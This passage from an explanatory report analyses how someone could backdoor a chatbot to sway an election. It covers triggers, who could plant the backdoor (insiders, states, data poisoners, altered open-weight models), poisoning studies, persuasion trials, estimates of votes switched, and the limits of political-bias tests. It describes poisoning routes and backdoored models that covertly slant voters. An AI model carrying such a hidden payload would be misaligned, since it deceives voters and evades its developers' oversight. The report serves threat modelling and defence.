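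Narrowing the trigger doesn't necessarily reduce misfires. Suppose the last four weeks bring another 6 million political conversations, all containing the date trigger. Adding the regional condition leaves 600,000 of them inside the trigger and moves 5.4 million outside it. At 1 misfire in 100,000, expected stray outputs rise from 500 to 554, while intended outputs fall by 90%. The attacker gains only if the extra condition also lowers the misfire rate, or if the main danger comes from voters who notice the payload when it works as intended.

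### What a threat model must state about the trigger

A threat model should give the following facts about each trigger it considers:

- the exact condition, and which similar conditions should not activate the payload;
- who puts the condition into the model's input, and whether that person knows its effect;
- the evidence that the model receives the information in each product, since an app, an API and a downloaded copy can differ;
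- how many voters' conversations contain the condition, and when;
- the activation and misfire rates, with the number and kind of test conversations behind them;
- whether tests before release included the condition, and whether outside testers could reproduce it;
- what happens if the election date, the candidates, the prompt format or the model itself changes before the vote.

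## Who could plant the backdoor, and how would it reach voters?

A trigger can affect an election only if someone has put the matching payload into a model that voters are using when the trigger appears. Six kinds of actor might try to do this, and their access to the model varies widely. A chief executive can change almost anything about the company's model, while an outsider can only publish text and hope that the company trains on it.

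| Actor | What they can change | What they know about later training | Who could stop them |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company's leadership | Data, weights, system prompt, tests and release date | Almost everything, because they approve it | Employees who refuse or report it, the board, outside auditors |
| One insider | Whatever the job gives access to, perhaps data or weights | Their own team's plans, and perhaps other teams' | Colleagues who must approve changes |
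| A government or party applying pressure | Nothing directly | What people in the company tell it | Leaders and staff who refuse, courts |
| An outsider who poisons web data | Public text that the company may or may not collect | Very little | Website owners, dataset compilers, the company's filters |
| A supplier of training data | The examples it sells | What its own examples are for, but little else | The customer |
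| A publisher of an altered open-weight model | All the weights, until someone downloads them | Nothing reliable, since every user can do something different | The hosting site and the firms that download the model |

### Insiders and the people who pressure them

Company leaders have the widest access and face the weakest checks. *AI Integrity*, a 2026 report by Dave Banerjee and Onni Aarne on protecting AI models from tampering, points out that senior executives can often override security controls, justify unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. But executives rarely train models themselves, so they would probably need help from engineers, any of whom could refuse or expose the plan.

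A junior engineer may have direct access to the training data and weights, and attracts less attention than an executive. Most of the data used after pretraining is private, so poisoning it usually requires an insider. *AI Integrity* suggests that companies probably check this data less strictly than text from the web. If an engineer poisons it halfway through development, colleagues' later training may remove the backdoor. The experiments described earlier gave very mixed results on whether backdoors survive further training.

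An insider might avoid the problem by replacing the finished model with a backdoored copy. In the running example, the company would then test one model in spring while voters used another in autumn. A company can guard against this by recording a *hash* of the tested weights and regularly comparing it with the hash of the model it is running. A hash is a short code that changes if any weight changes. *AI Integrity* also recommends requiring more than one person to approve a release.

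It isn't clear that companies do this reliably. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (January 2026), a rough research note, describes three levels of protection. At the lowest, a company only audits the trained model. The second level adds safeguards against anyone swapping the deployed model or its prompt, and the highest adds a tamper-proof record of all training data. The note's author suspects that the leading companies are at the lowest level, where swapping the model would probably be easier than poisoning its data.

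An insider could also edit the weights directly, as in the November 2026 demonstration mentioned earlier. But comparing the edited weights with the original version can reveal the change, according to TechRadar's *Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code*.

A government or party outside the company needs someone inside to act for it. It might offer the company exclusive contracts or threaten to label it a supply-chain risk. A foreign state could also recruit an employee or break into the company's network. *AI Integrity* ranks states as the most likely attackers because they have the money, the motive and a record of similar operations. That ranking covers every kind of tampering with AI models, though, and a state that wants to influence one election has cheaper options.

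### Poisoned web pages

An outsider first has to get text into the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that this could be cheap. Many image datasets were lists of web addresses, and anyone who acquired an address after the list was published could change what later users downloaded from it. For $60, the researchers could have controlled 0.01% of the images in either of two very large datasets. They also found that Wikipedia's downloadable copies were made on a predictable schedule, so a false edit timed to that schedule could remain in the copy after an editor had removed it from the site.

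Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers of all ten datasets they studied, and six added checks that downloaded files still match the originals. At the time, the researchers knew of no real attack of this kind. *AI Integrity* cites one from 2025, in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories that DeepSeek-R1 used for training. This reportedly let users get around the model's safety restrictions. The case suggests that a lone outsider can affect a major model, but the payload was unrelated to persuasion.

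If an attacker needed a fixed share of the data, larger models would be harder to poison, because they train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) by pretraining models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They gave the larger models proportionally more text and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which were meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

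The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size tested, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text.

Later work, including *AI Integrity*, uses 250 documents as a rough threshold for backdoors in general, but the experiment doesn't support this. When triggered, its backdoor produces gibberish whatever the question, so the model doesn't need to understand what it was asked. Souly and colleagues also tested a backdoor that switches the model from English to German. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the training data, but this behavior is simple too. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. The researchers didn't test whether either backdoor would survive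 the training that turns a pretrained model into a chatbot.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a backdoor planted during pretraining survives later clean training, using models with up to 4 billion parameters. Their hypothetical attacker could poison up to 0.1% of the pretraining data and knew nothing about the three stages of clean training that followed. The backdoor was meant to make the model output a fixed computer command. With one kind of trigger, the largest model produced the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of triggered prompts, but with another kind it did so on only 10.5%. The backdoor activated more often in larger models. In a single training run with 2,500 poisoned documents, a far smaller share of the data, the rate was 1.4%.

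A backdoor from pretraining can survive later training that the attacker can't see. Hu and colleagues leave open whether this also holds for a payload that the model has to compose for each situation, such as political persuasion.

The results for slant are less favourable to the attacker. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. With 0.1% of the text poisoned, the smallest model chose the favoured company 18.6 percentage points more often than a clean model did, and the largest 19.0 points more. After ordinary chatbot training, those gains fell to 7.4 and 2.6 points.

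This reverses the trend that Hu and colleagues found, in which larger models kept more of the backdoor. Later training may remove a preference without a separate trigger more easily than a fixed command with one, but the two studies also used different models and training. Zhang and colleagues' poisoned product comparisons, described earlier, had stronger lasting effects in somewhat larger models. It is too early to say that ordinary training protects a chatbot from this kind of slant.

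Graf and colleagues also estimated how much planted text would reach the training data. They simulated comments on real web pages without posting any. About 3.4% of the pages had comment sections, software that extracts text from pages kept 71.9% of the comments, and 5.5% of those passed one public dataset's filters. Multiplying the three gives 0.13%, so an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned ones into the data. The true number may be higher, because the estimate doesn't account for websites' hidden defences against automated posting.

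Better filters would force an attacker to plant even more text. *AI Integrity* calculates that if a filter caught 99.9% of poisoned text, an attacker who needed 250 documents to get through would have to plant about 250,000. The report presents this as a weakness of filtering, since those documents would still make up only 0.00029% of a very large training set. But planting that many is a big campaign for someone trying not to attract attention.

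An outsider also has to act long before the vote. The poisoned text must be online when the company collects its training data, perhaps before the parties have chosen their candidates. A party or a lasting political issue is therefore a more realistic target than a particular candidate. The outsider also can't know which system prompt the finished chatbot will use. Graf and colleagues suggest that poisoning may be easier in languages with little text online, so elections in countries that use those languages could be more exposed than American ones.

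### Data suppliers and altered models

Data suppliers have a more direct route, because customers pay for their examples and intend to train on them. Souly and colleagues note that companies often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate. They add that researchers have studied this risk less. In their fine-tuning experiments, a fixed number of poisoned examples worked about as well among 100,000 clean examples as among 1,000.

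Those payloads weren't political, but Yan and colleagues slanted a model's answers about Joe Biden with a few dozen examples. Balanced examples about him weakened the effect, and a supplier probably won't know whether the customer has any. A customer that keeps good records can also trace suspicious data back to the supplier. *AI Integrity* recommends treating bought data with extra care and says that suppliers still need better ways to prove nobody has tampered with it.

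Someone who publishes an open-weight model can alter it directly, without having to get anything past a developer's filters. Huynh and Hardouin's *PoisonGPT* (2023) describes how they altered GPT-J-6B, a model from the research group EleutherAI, to say that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon. They uploaded it to Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, under a name one letter different from EleutherAI's. On a benchmark of toxic language, the altered model's accuracy was within 0.1 percentage points of the original's.

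That similarity is weaker evidence of stealth than it sounds, because a toxicity benchmark is unlikely to include questions about the moon landing. The demonstration also didn't show that anyone was fooled. According to the AI Incident Database, the model's page warned that it was not the real EleutherAI and was only for research, and Hugging Face disabled the page after Huynh and Hardouin disclosed the alteration. Their company was about to launch a tool for proving where models come from. Still, they showed that someone could alter a model and put it where other developers might download it.

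Hosting companies can scan models before offering them. Microsoft does this for widely used models on its Foundry platform, but the scan checks for malicious code and can miss a backdoor in the weights. A firm that has a trusted copy of the original model can compare the model with that copy. But if the original developer planted the backdoor, there may be no clean copy.

### A major company's chatbot

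Suppose an engineer in the running example adds a date-triggered backdoor in February. If the company is still training the model, the weights will change again before release, and perhaps afterwards, because large companies keep updating models already in use. Each update might weaken the backdoor, even if no one else knows it is there. If the company runs the model in its own app and includes the date in the system prompt, the trigger will reach every user at the same time in autumn.

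By then, the company may have replaced the model, in which case the backdoor would reach few voters unless the new model had inherited it. *AI Integrity* warns that new models could inherit backdoors when companies train them on text that old models wrote. It is unknown whether a political payload and its trigger would both survive that process.

This pathway offers the largest audience. It also gives the company the most chances to disrupt the backdoor, even by accident.

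### A downloaded model in another firm's product

A news website might instead download an open-weight model in spring and build a chatbot for its readers. Running the model unchanged leaves the backdoor intact. Fine-tuning it first on the site's own articles might remove most of the backdoor or barely weaken it, depending on how the model's publisher installed it and what the articles contain.

The publisher does not control the website's system prompt, so a model with a date trigger may never be given the date. If the trigger were a candidate's name, readers would still supply it in their questions, but so would testers.

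A backdoored model is more likely to still be in use on election day if a website has its own copy than if it is in a major company's chatbot, because nobody outside the website can update or withdraw that copy. For the same reason, a warning from the hosting site may not reach the people who need it. One small website would have few readers to influence, so the model's publisher would need many firms, or one very popular product, to use it.

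### A voter-information or campaign tool

An election office might pay a contractor for a chatbot that explains how to register and where to vote. The contractor could use a large company's model through an API or run a downloaded one. The company can change the API model's weights when it updates the model, unless the contractor can choose a fixed version, while a downloaded model's weights stay the same until the contractor changes them.

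Such a tool is very likely to receive the information that triggers a backdoor. Its system prompt might contain the date, the region and the name of the election, and the office would want it running until the polls close. But testers who use the real prompt would supply most of the same information, so their tests would miss only a trigger that appears later, such as a date in the final weeks of the campaign.

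A campaign tool is different because everyone expects it to take sides. Candidate B's campaign can openly tell its chatbot to praise B, so it needs no backdoor for that. A backdoor would make sense in a tool that candidate A's campaign used, where it might weaken A's speeches or give volunteers bad advice. Voters would hear or read what the model helped write without ever talking to it. *AI company insiders can bias models for election*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar point about people who use a slanted chatbot to check facts or write articles and then spread its errors.

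### Is a captured company the main danger?

The LessWrong essay behind the insider scenario described earlier argues that the greatest danger is a *captured* company, one whose resources serve a political actor or a group of its own staff. Its author thinks current models are already persuasive enough. Companies do most of their testing just before a release, and their tests of political balance are shorter and tidier than real conversations. Employees who noticed something might also keep quiet, because whistleblowers have little protection.

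The essay's author acknowledges relying on published company policies and news reports for evidence on internal controls, and calls the conclusions about governance general intuitions.

In May 2026, Banerjee made a more optimistic case about secret loyalties. He also considers company leaders and states the most worrying attackers, but he thinks that defenders have five advantages over them that they don't have against an AI that develops harmful goals by accident:

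- Defenders may be able to repeat the attacker's method and learn what traces it leaves, though Banerjee calls this a weak claim.
- He expects attackers to use AI researchers to do the technical work, so their written instructions could expose them.
- One attacker is unlikely to compromise every leading company, so defenders can compare different companies' models.
- A company that catches an attacker can remove that person and retrain the model.
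- The list of likely principals is short, with about 25 high-priority names, or 500 to 2,000 lower-priority ones if it includes everyone with enough access.

Banerjee doesn't claim that this makes defence easy, and he isn't confident that companies have the necessary monitoring and security in place.

The disagreement is partly about what the attacker wants. Banerjee is mainly concerned with loyalties that could help someone seize power, and he expects attackers to wait until AI can do most AI research. The LessWrong author is concerned with shifting an election by a few percentage points, which might require much less. If a few dozen slanted examples are enough, the attacker doesn't need an AI researcher and so leaves behind no instructions to one.

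They also make different assumptions about who controls the defences. Monitoring works against an engineer whose managers want to catch them. If the managers are the attackers, they may control the logs and choose the auditors, and nobody inside can simply remove them. Banerjee's advantages then depend on an independent person having access to the model and its records.

Elections make some of these advantages more useful and others less. Testers have an even shorter list of principals to check because they know who the candidates are, although they still have to ask their questions with the trigger present. Comparing companies' models is less useful because, as Timoneda found, their political answers already differ for ordinary reasons. Catching the attacker after the vote would prevent a second attempt but wouldn't change the result of that election.

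The LessWrong author is right that no other actor has as much access as a captured company. But leaders who agree on the plan have little need for a backdoor, as explained earlier. A small group hiding from its colleagues does need one, and Banerjee's defences should work best against such a group. The most important question for this attack is therefore whether companies have put those defences in place, and there is little public evidence about this.

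### Stating access and pathway in a threat model

A threat model must specify who the actor is, which data, weights or prompts they can change, at what stage, and whose approval they need. It must also cover the filtering, training and testing that come afterwards, and how much the actor knows about them. To show how the backdoor would reach voters, it must identify the product and every point before the vote at which someone might change the weights, leave out the trigger information or replace the model. Without these details, a claim such as "a foreign state could backdoor a chatbot" is too vague to assess.

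In the running example, the statement might be that an engineer can add fine-tuning data in February but can't edit the system prompt. Training continues until April, testing takes place in May, and the company's own app supplies the date. The company plans to replace the model in September, two months before the vote. Unless the backdoor carries over to the new model, the replacement would protect almost every voter, even if nobody discovered the backdoor.

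## Could it change the result of an election?

A backdoored chatbot could plausibly decide an election won by a few tenths of a percentage point or less. It would probably not erase candidate A's one-point lead in the running example, based on the best available figures. A conversation with a chatbot can change political opinions and some people's stated vote, but few voters discuss elections with chatbots. No trial has tested a backdoored model on voters, so any estimate has to combine results from experiments that weren't designed to be combined.

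The payload could slant answers about candidates or summaries that other people then publish, give false information about voting, or change who turns out. A voter who switches from A to B cuts A's lead by two votes, so 50,000 switches would erase it. A supporter of A who stays home, or a new voter who turns out for B, cuts it by only one, so erasing the lead would take 100,000 of them.

### Slanted answers about candidates

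Slanted answers have the most evidence behind them. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy statement before and after talking with a model prompted to argue for one side. The conversations averaged nine minutes. Compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation, participants moved 9.4 points towards the model's side on a 100-point scale in the average condition. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training would move people 15.9 points.

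The most effective prompt told models to provide facts and evidence, which made them 27% more persuasive than models simply told to be as persuasive as they could. Tailoring the arguments to the participant added less than one point.

Fine-tuning open-weight models on successful conversations did not clearly make them more persuasive. Adding a second model trained to pick the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies gained 2.3 points, but that model has to run alongside the chatbot. A backdoor that exists only in the chatbot's weights would therefore probably be about as persuasive as an ordinary model openly told to argue for a candidate.

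Those trials concerned policies, but Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) studied candidates in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. Before the 2024 presidential election, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on both studies, Vargiu and Nai (2025) put the effect at 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale of candidate preference. AEI, an American think tank, highlights a larger figure of 3.9 points, which applies only to likely Trump voters who talked with the pro-Harris model.

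Stated votes moved less. After the conversation, participants were 2.1 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Harris if the model had argued for her, and 1.4 points more likely to choose Trump if it had argued for him. Both shifts are still larger than most campaigning achieves. Vargiu and Nai estimate that political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one point.

The effects were larger elsewhere. In Canada, the equivalent gains were 5.0 points for Mark Carney and 7.2 for Pierre Poilievre, although Poilievre's fell to 2.5 when the model avoided facts. In Massachusetts, a chatbot shifted support for a ballot measure on psychedelic drugs by more than ten points. Most Americans presumably had firmer opinions about Trump than about psychedelics, so a slanted chatbot might influence a referendum or a local contest more than a presidential race.

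Lin and colleagues' participants knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), but people using a backdoored chatbot would not. The closest match is an experiment by Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*. They gave 299 American Democrats and Republicans a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5 without mentioning that it might be biased. In one task, participants learned about an obscure political topic. In the other, they acted as a mayor dividing money among four public services, and discussed their plan with the model.

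Participants generally moved towards the model's politics, even when they belonged to the other party. Democrats who talked with the conservative model gave veterans' services 5.5 percentage points more of the budget and education 5.7 points less. Republicans who talked with the liberal model raised education by 5.0 points and cut public safety by 6.6 points. The effect was less consistent for the obscure topics, partly because the neutral model also moved people in a liberal direction on two of them. Fisher and colleagues measured only immediate effects, and nobody in the experiment chose a candidate.

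There is less doubt that newer models are persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. In the two studies that included debaters, the models moved British participants about 14 points on policy questions, while elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them 8.3 points. Professional canvassers achieved 6.9 points in a later study.

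Speed and length seem to explain most of the difference. The models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. Models held to roughly the debaters' length and speed did no better than coached debaters.

### Do persuasive answers have to be false?

Persuasive models tend to make more false claims, but the false claims don't seem to be why they persuade people. In the 2025 trials, Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims and rated 81% of them accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62% when the researchers prompted it to use facts and evidence. In the most persuasive conditions, 29.7% of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16.0%. When the researchers told a Llama model to make things up, its claims became less accurate, but it was no more persuasive.

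In the 2026 comparison with human experts, persuasion also depended more closely on the total number of claims than on the number of accurate ones. Participants couldn't tell when claims were inaccurate, as the share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that the other side had lied or made things up.

A backdoor could therefore favour candidate B by choosing which true facts to present. It would probably also produce some false claims, because a model that makes many claims gets some wrong. Lin and colleagues told their models to stay factual but still found errors, and the models arguing for right-leaning candidates made more of them in all three countries.

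### How long the effects last

Most of the effect fades, which gives an attacker a reason to wait until the last weeks of the campaign. In the 2025 British trials, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the 2026 trials, an initial effect of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9 five to ten months later.

Lin and colleagues estimate that slightly more than a third of their American effect lasted for over a month, or about a quarter if everyone who didn't answer the follow-up had returned to their original view. These estimates compare each person's initial shift with their shift at the follow-up. A simpler comparison between people who had talked with the pro-Harris and pro-Trump models gave weaker results. The difference in candidate preference was no longer statistically significant, nor was the difference in votes for Trump, but votes for Harris still differed by 3.0 points.

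In the running example, if a model were slanted all year, much of its influence from spring would fade before the election unless voters kept using it. A date-triggered backdoor that activated in the last four weeks would reach fewer people, but less of its effect would fade before they voted.

### Turnout, false voting information and republished text

A model can encourage a candidate's supporters to vote. In the US trial, Harris supporters rated themselves 2.4 points more likely to vote after talking with the pro-Harris model, and Trump supporters rated themselves 2.6 points more likely after talking with the pro-Trump model. A neutral chatbot may also have this effect. In an experiment with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas, people who used a nonpartisan election chatbot reported a stronger intention to vote (*A nonpartisan source-grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy*,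 2026).

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured something closer to behaviour than a stated intention to vote. They asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Talking with a persuasive model raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. However, signing takes much less effort than going to a polling station, and participants were already online and being paid.

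The petition studies also suggest that persuasion and mobilization are different tasks. The models changed opinions mainly among people who hadn't supported the cause, but behaviour mainly among people who already did. The fact-heavy approach that worked well for opinions was the least effective at getting signatures. A payload designed to win over A's supporters might therefore do less to get B's supporters to vote.

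There is much less evidence that a chatbot can keep people from voting. In Lin and colleagues' US trial, a chatbot that argued for one candidate had no clear effect on how likely the other candidate's supporters were to vote.

False voting information could prevent people from voting without changing their political views, and ordinary chatbots already make mistakes about elections. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of answers about elections from four major chatbots contained at least one factual error. The States United Democracy Center found that ChatGPT and Google's AI directed voters to their state's official election website less than half the time. According to CyberScoop, 88.9% of ChatGPT's lists of candidates in primaries for governor were incomplete.

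So many innocent errors would make a deliberate one somewhat harder to notice. But none of these studies counted people who failed to vote because of an error, and a false deadline hurts both candidates unless the model can tell their supporters apart. Suppose 700,000 voters ask the chatbot about the election, and about half of them support A. To erase A's lead this way, the chatbot would have to stop more than a quarter of A's supporters in that group from voting without stopping any of B's. A payload that did this would probably lead to many complaints before the polls closed.

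Slanted summaries could influence people who never open a chatbot if journalists, campaigners or ordinary users republish them. The best evidence comes from the 2025 British trials, in which some participants read a 200-word persuasive message instead of having a conversation. Conversations were 41% more persuasive than messages with one model and 52% more with another, so the messages had roughly two-thirds of the effect. However, the researchers had instructed the models to persuade, and participants were paid to read the messages. No trial has measured how a subtly slanted summary affects readers after an editor has handled it.

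### Can a slant persuade people who don't notice it?

In Fisher and colleagues' experiment, only 54% of the people who talked with a biased model recognized the bias. The researchers found no significant difference between the people who noticed and those who didn't. The biased models used much the same persuasive techniques as the neutral one, but the conservative model talked more about security and the liberal one more about fairness.

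This is good evidence that a slant can influence people who don't notice it. It is weaker evidence that noticing the slant makes no difference, because the groups were small and the participants who noticed may have differed from the others in many ways.

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports two trials, with 1,992 and 1,216 Americans, in which some participants, chosen at random, read a warning before talking with a model instructed to change their minds. The warnings cut the persuasive effect by nearly half. Secrecy therefore probably helps an attacker, because people who don't expect persuasion are less guarded.

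A slant may also have to be weaker to escape notice, and nobody has measured how much less persuasive that would make it. The 2026 trials suggest that a less overwhelming argument can still persuade. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the models write shorter and slower replies, factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, but the persuasive effect fell by only 4.2 points, from about 14 to 10.

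But even those 12 claims were part of an open argument for one side. An answer that looks balanced has to include points for candidate A as well as B, and these would presumably cancel part of the effect. The trials support the idea that a slant can persuade individual voters who don't notice it, but they don't show whether a slant too small for a careful tester to measure would still win votes.

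### How many voters ask a chatbot about an election?

The audience for an election-targeted backdoor is much smaller than the number of people who use chatbots. Pew Research Center (2026) found that roughly a quarter of American adults use chatbots every day. But in a Pew survey of 5,273 adults on October 12–18, just before the midterms, only 8% said they were using chatbots to find information about the elections (*Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information*, 2026). Their most common purposes included learning candidates' positions and checking facts.

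Other surveys give different figures because they ask different questions:

- *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) found in May that 15% of registered voters planned to get political information from chatbots.
- Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) found in April that 56% of adults never used chatbots to inform themselves about politics, and that 63% were uncomfortable using one to help choose a candidate.
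- The UK AI Security Institute found that 13% of eligible British voters had used chatbots for political information around the 2024 general election.

The October figure is the most useful because it describes what people were doing shortly before a vote. It may still be too low for voters, who are probably more interested in election information than adults in general. It may also miss people who read an AI summary above their search results without thinking of it as a chatbot.

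Some of these conversations are about how to vote. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal Democrat who was torn between two candidates for mayor and wanted to stop the Republican, Spencer Pratt. Anthropic's Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass. Nothing suggests that this answer came from a backdoor, but a backdoored model would have been well placed to sway her vote.

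### Working out the votes

In the running example, the number of net switches from A to B is 10 million voters multiplied by four shares: the share of voters who use the chatbot, the share of those users who discuss the election with it, the share of those who get triggered answers, and the net share of those who then switch.

Survey figures can replace two of the assumptions. Tech Newsday's *Americans are using AI chatbots more than ever, but most remain skeptical* reports that 44% of adults have used ChatGPT, the most popular chatbot, and that 51% use no chatbot. If 8% of adults look for election information on chatbots, they make up about 16% of the 49% who use chatbots. Applying that share to ChatGPT's users gives about 7% of the electorate, or 704,000 voters. This assumes that everyone who has used ChatGPT and asks a chatbot about the election asks ChatGPT.

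The trials allow a rough estimate of how many people switch candidates. In the US trial, people who talked with the pro-Harris model were 3.06 percentage points more likely to choose Harris than people who talked with the pro-Trump model, and 2.22 points less likely to choose Trump. Harris's lead differed by 5.28 points between the two groups. If each model caused half of that difference, one model moved the lead by 2.64 points. Each person who switches from one candidate to the other changes the lead by two votes, so this equals about 1.3 net switches per 100 people. The same calculation gives about 3.9 for Lin and colleagues' Polish trial and 4.6 for their Canadian one.

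No survey or trial shows how many conversations would contain the trigger, so that share remains an assumption throughout.

| Input | Cautious assumptions | High assumptions | Sourced figures, low | Sourced figures, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voters who use the chatbot | 30% | 60% | 44% | 44% |
| Users who discuss the election with it | 10% | 40% | 16% | 16% |
| Those who get triggered answers | 50% | 100% | 50% (assumed) | 100% (assumed) |
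| Net switches among them | 2% | 4% | 1.3% | 4.6% |
| **Net switches from A to B** | **3,000** | **96,000** | **about 4,600** | **about 32,000** |

The backdoor erases A's lead only under the high assumptions, which require 24% of all voters to discuss the election with the same chatbot. With the sourced figures, it could overturn a lead of about 0.09 percentage points in the low case and 0.65 in the high case. About 7% of the people who discussed the election with the chatbot would have to switch to overturn A's lead, which is well above the result from any of the three countries.

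The result in the high case depends heavily on how many voters look for election information on chatbots. If 15% did, as in the May survey, about 62,000 voters would switch and B would win. The share of Americans who get news from chatbots rose from 6% in 2024 to 11% in 2026, according to AP-NORC's *State of the facts 2026* (2026).

The sourced figures may overstate the effect. They are based on the assumption that every triggered conversation is as persuasive as one in a trial, where a capable model openly argued for a candidate and a paid participant stayed to the end. A voter at home may ask one question and leave. In Fisher and colleagues' task on obscure topics, about 81% of participants began by asking what the topic was, much as they would with a search engine. Lin and colleagues recorded stated votes, not actual ones. Vargiu and Nai add that voters outside a trial meet many competing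 messages and can ignore any of them. If voters had their conversations a month before the election and a third of the effect remained, the high case would fall from 32,000 switches to about 11,000.

The figures could also be too low, because they leave out turnout and republished summaries and count only one conversation per voter. Someone might ask the same chatbot about the election every day for a month. Hackenburg and colleagues say future work should test whether repeated conversations sustain or add to the effect.

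### From persuasion trials to election results

The argument for taking the insider scenario seriously relies on persuasion trials. Its supporters argue that a slanted chatbot could change the result of an election because chatbots already change political attitudes without special training, and recent American presidential elections came down to states with margins under 3%. They accept that changing someone's view of a policy isn't the same as changing their vote, and that some of the trials used models trained specifically to persuade, which an attacker probably wouldn't do.

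The caveat about votes is serious because Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation, across the conditions in their petition studies, between how much a model changed attitudes and how much it changed behaviour. The caveat about training matters less, because ordinary models with a suitable prompt produced most of the effect in the 2025 trials.

A bigger problem is that the argument compares an effect on chatbot users to a margin among all voters. Overturning a 3-point lead requires 1.5% of all voters to switch. If only 7% of voters discuss the election with the chatbot, about 21% of them would have to switch, more than four times the Canadian figure. Targeting the closest states wouldn't solve this, because it wouldn't increase the share of voters there who ask a chatbot about politics.

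The argument is much stronger for extremely close elections. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. Even the low case above would have been more than enough to reverse that margin. But an attacker can't know even months in advance that an election will be so close, so they would have to accept the cost and risk of a backdoor for a small chance that it decides the result.

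## Could it be found or removed before release?

A company could find some election-targeted backdoors before it releases a model, but probably not with the political tests that companies now publish. Those tests measure a model's answers to prompts that testers write, and none of the prompts may contain the trigger, such as an autumn date. Testers have a better chance if they vary the likely triggers, screen the training data or examine the model's internal activity. Methods for removing backdoors have also improved, although researchers have tested them mostly on hidden behaviors much simpler than political persuasion.

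### Tests of political even-handedness

A company can check whether its chatbot favours one side by making the same request on behalf of each side and comparing the answers. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) calls this method *paired prompts*. One prompt might ask the model to defend the Democrats' health policy, and the other to defend the Republicans'. A second model grades the answers, mainly on *even-handedness*, which is whether they are equally helpful, detailed and well supported. A model that wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would get a low score. The grader also notes whether the answers acknowledge opposing views and whether the model refused either request.

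Anthropic tested six models for even-handedness on 1,350 pairs of prompts covering 150 topics. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, OpenAI's GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. In April 2026, the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 96% and Opus 4.7 95%, according to AI Productivity's *Anthropic Publishes Election Safeguard Benchmarks Ahead of US Midterms*.

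The grading seems fairly reliable. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main grader, agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of the pairs that both graded, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time. But the two models differed in some systematic ways. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes pairs that GPT-5 rated as even-handed even though one answer had a neutral, helpful tone but didn't do what the prompt asked.

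Paired prompts would probably catch a model that favoured one party all year. They would probably also catch a backdoor triggered by a candidate's name, if the company wrote pairs about the candidates. They provide much weaker evidence about a backdoor triggered by a date, even though Anthropic made the test more realistic by giving Claude the system prompt from its app.

Anthropic acknowledges that the test covers mainly American politics and grades one answer to one short prompt at a time. A voter may ask five follow-up questions, mention a job or a sick parent, and never use a phrase like "argue that". OpenAI similarly objected that earlier tests of political bias covered only a small part of everyday use. It built its own test from more realistic, open-ended conversations, but left out answers that rely on web search, which many voters' questions about a current campaign would require.

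Companies also run tests specifically for elections, but these mostly check whether a model will help a user manipulate voters. An election-targeted backdoor would instead manipulate a user who is a voter making an innocent request. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its models 300 harmful requests, such as requests for election misinformation, and 300 legitimate ones. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600 and Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%. Longer simulations tested whether the models would help with influence operations.

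### How many questions would a tester need?

If a fraction *q* of possible test prompts contain the trigger, the chance that *n* randomly drawn prompts all miss it is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. If *q* is 1 in 10,000, a test of 1,000 prompts has about a 90% chance of missing the trigger. The tester would need about 30,000 prompts for a 95% chance of including it at least once.

If *q* is zero, as it is for an October trigger when every test conversation is dated in May, running more prompts won't reveal the backdoor.

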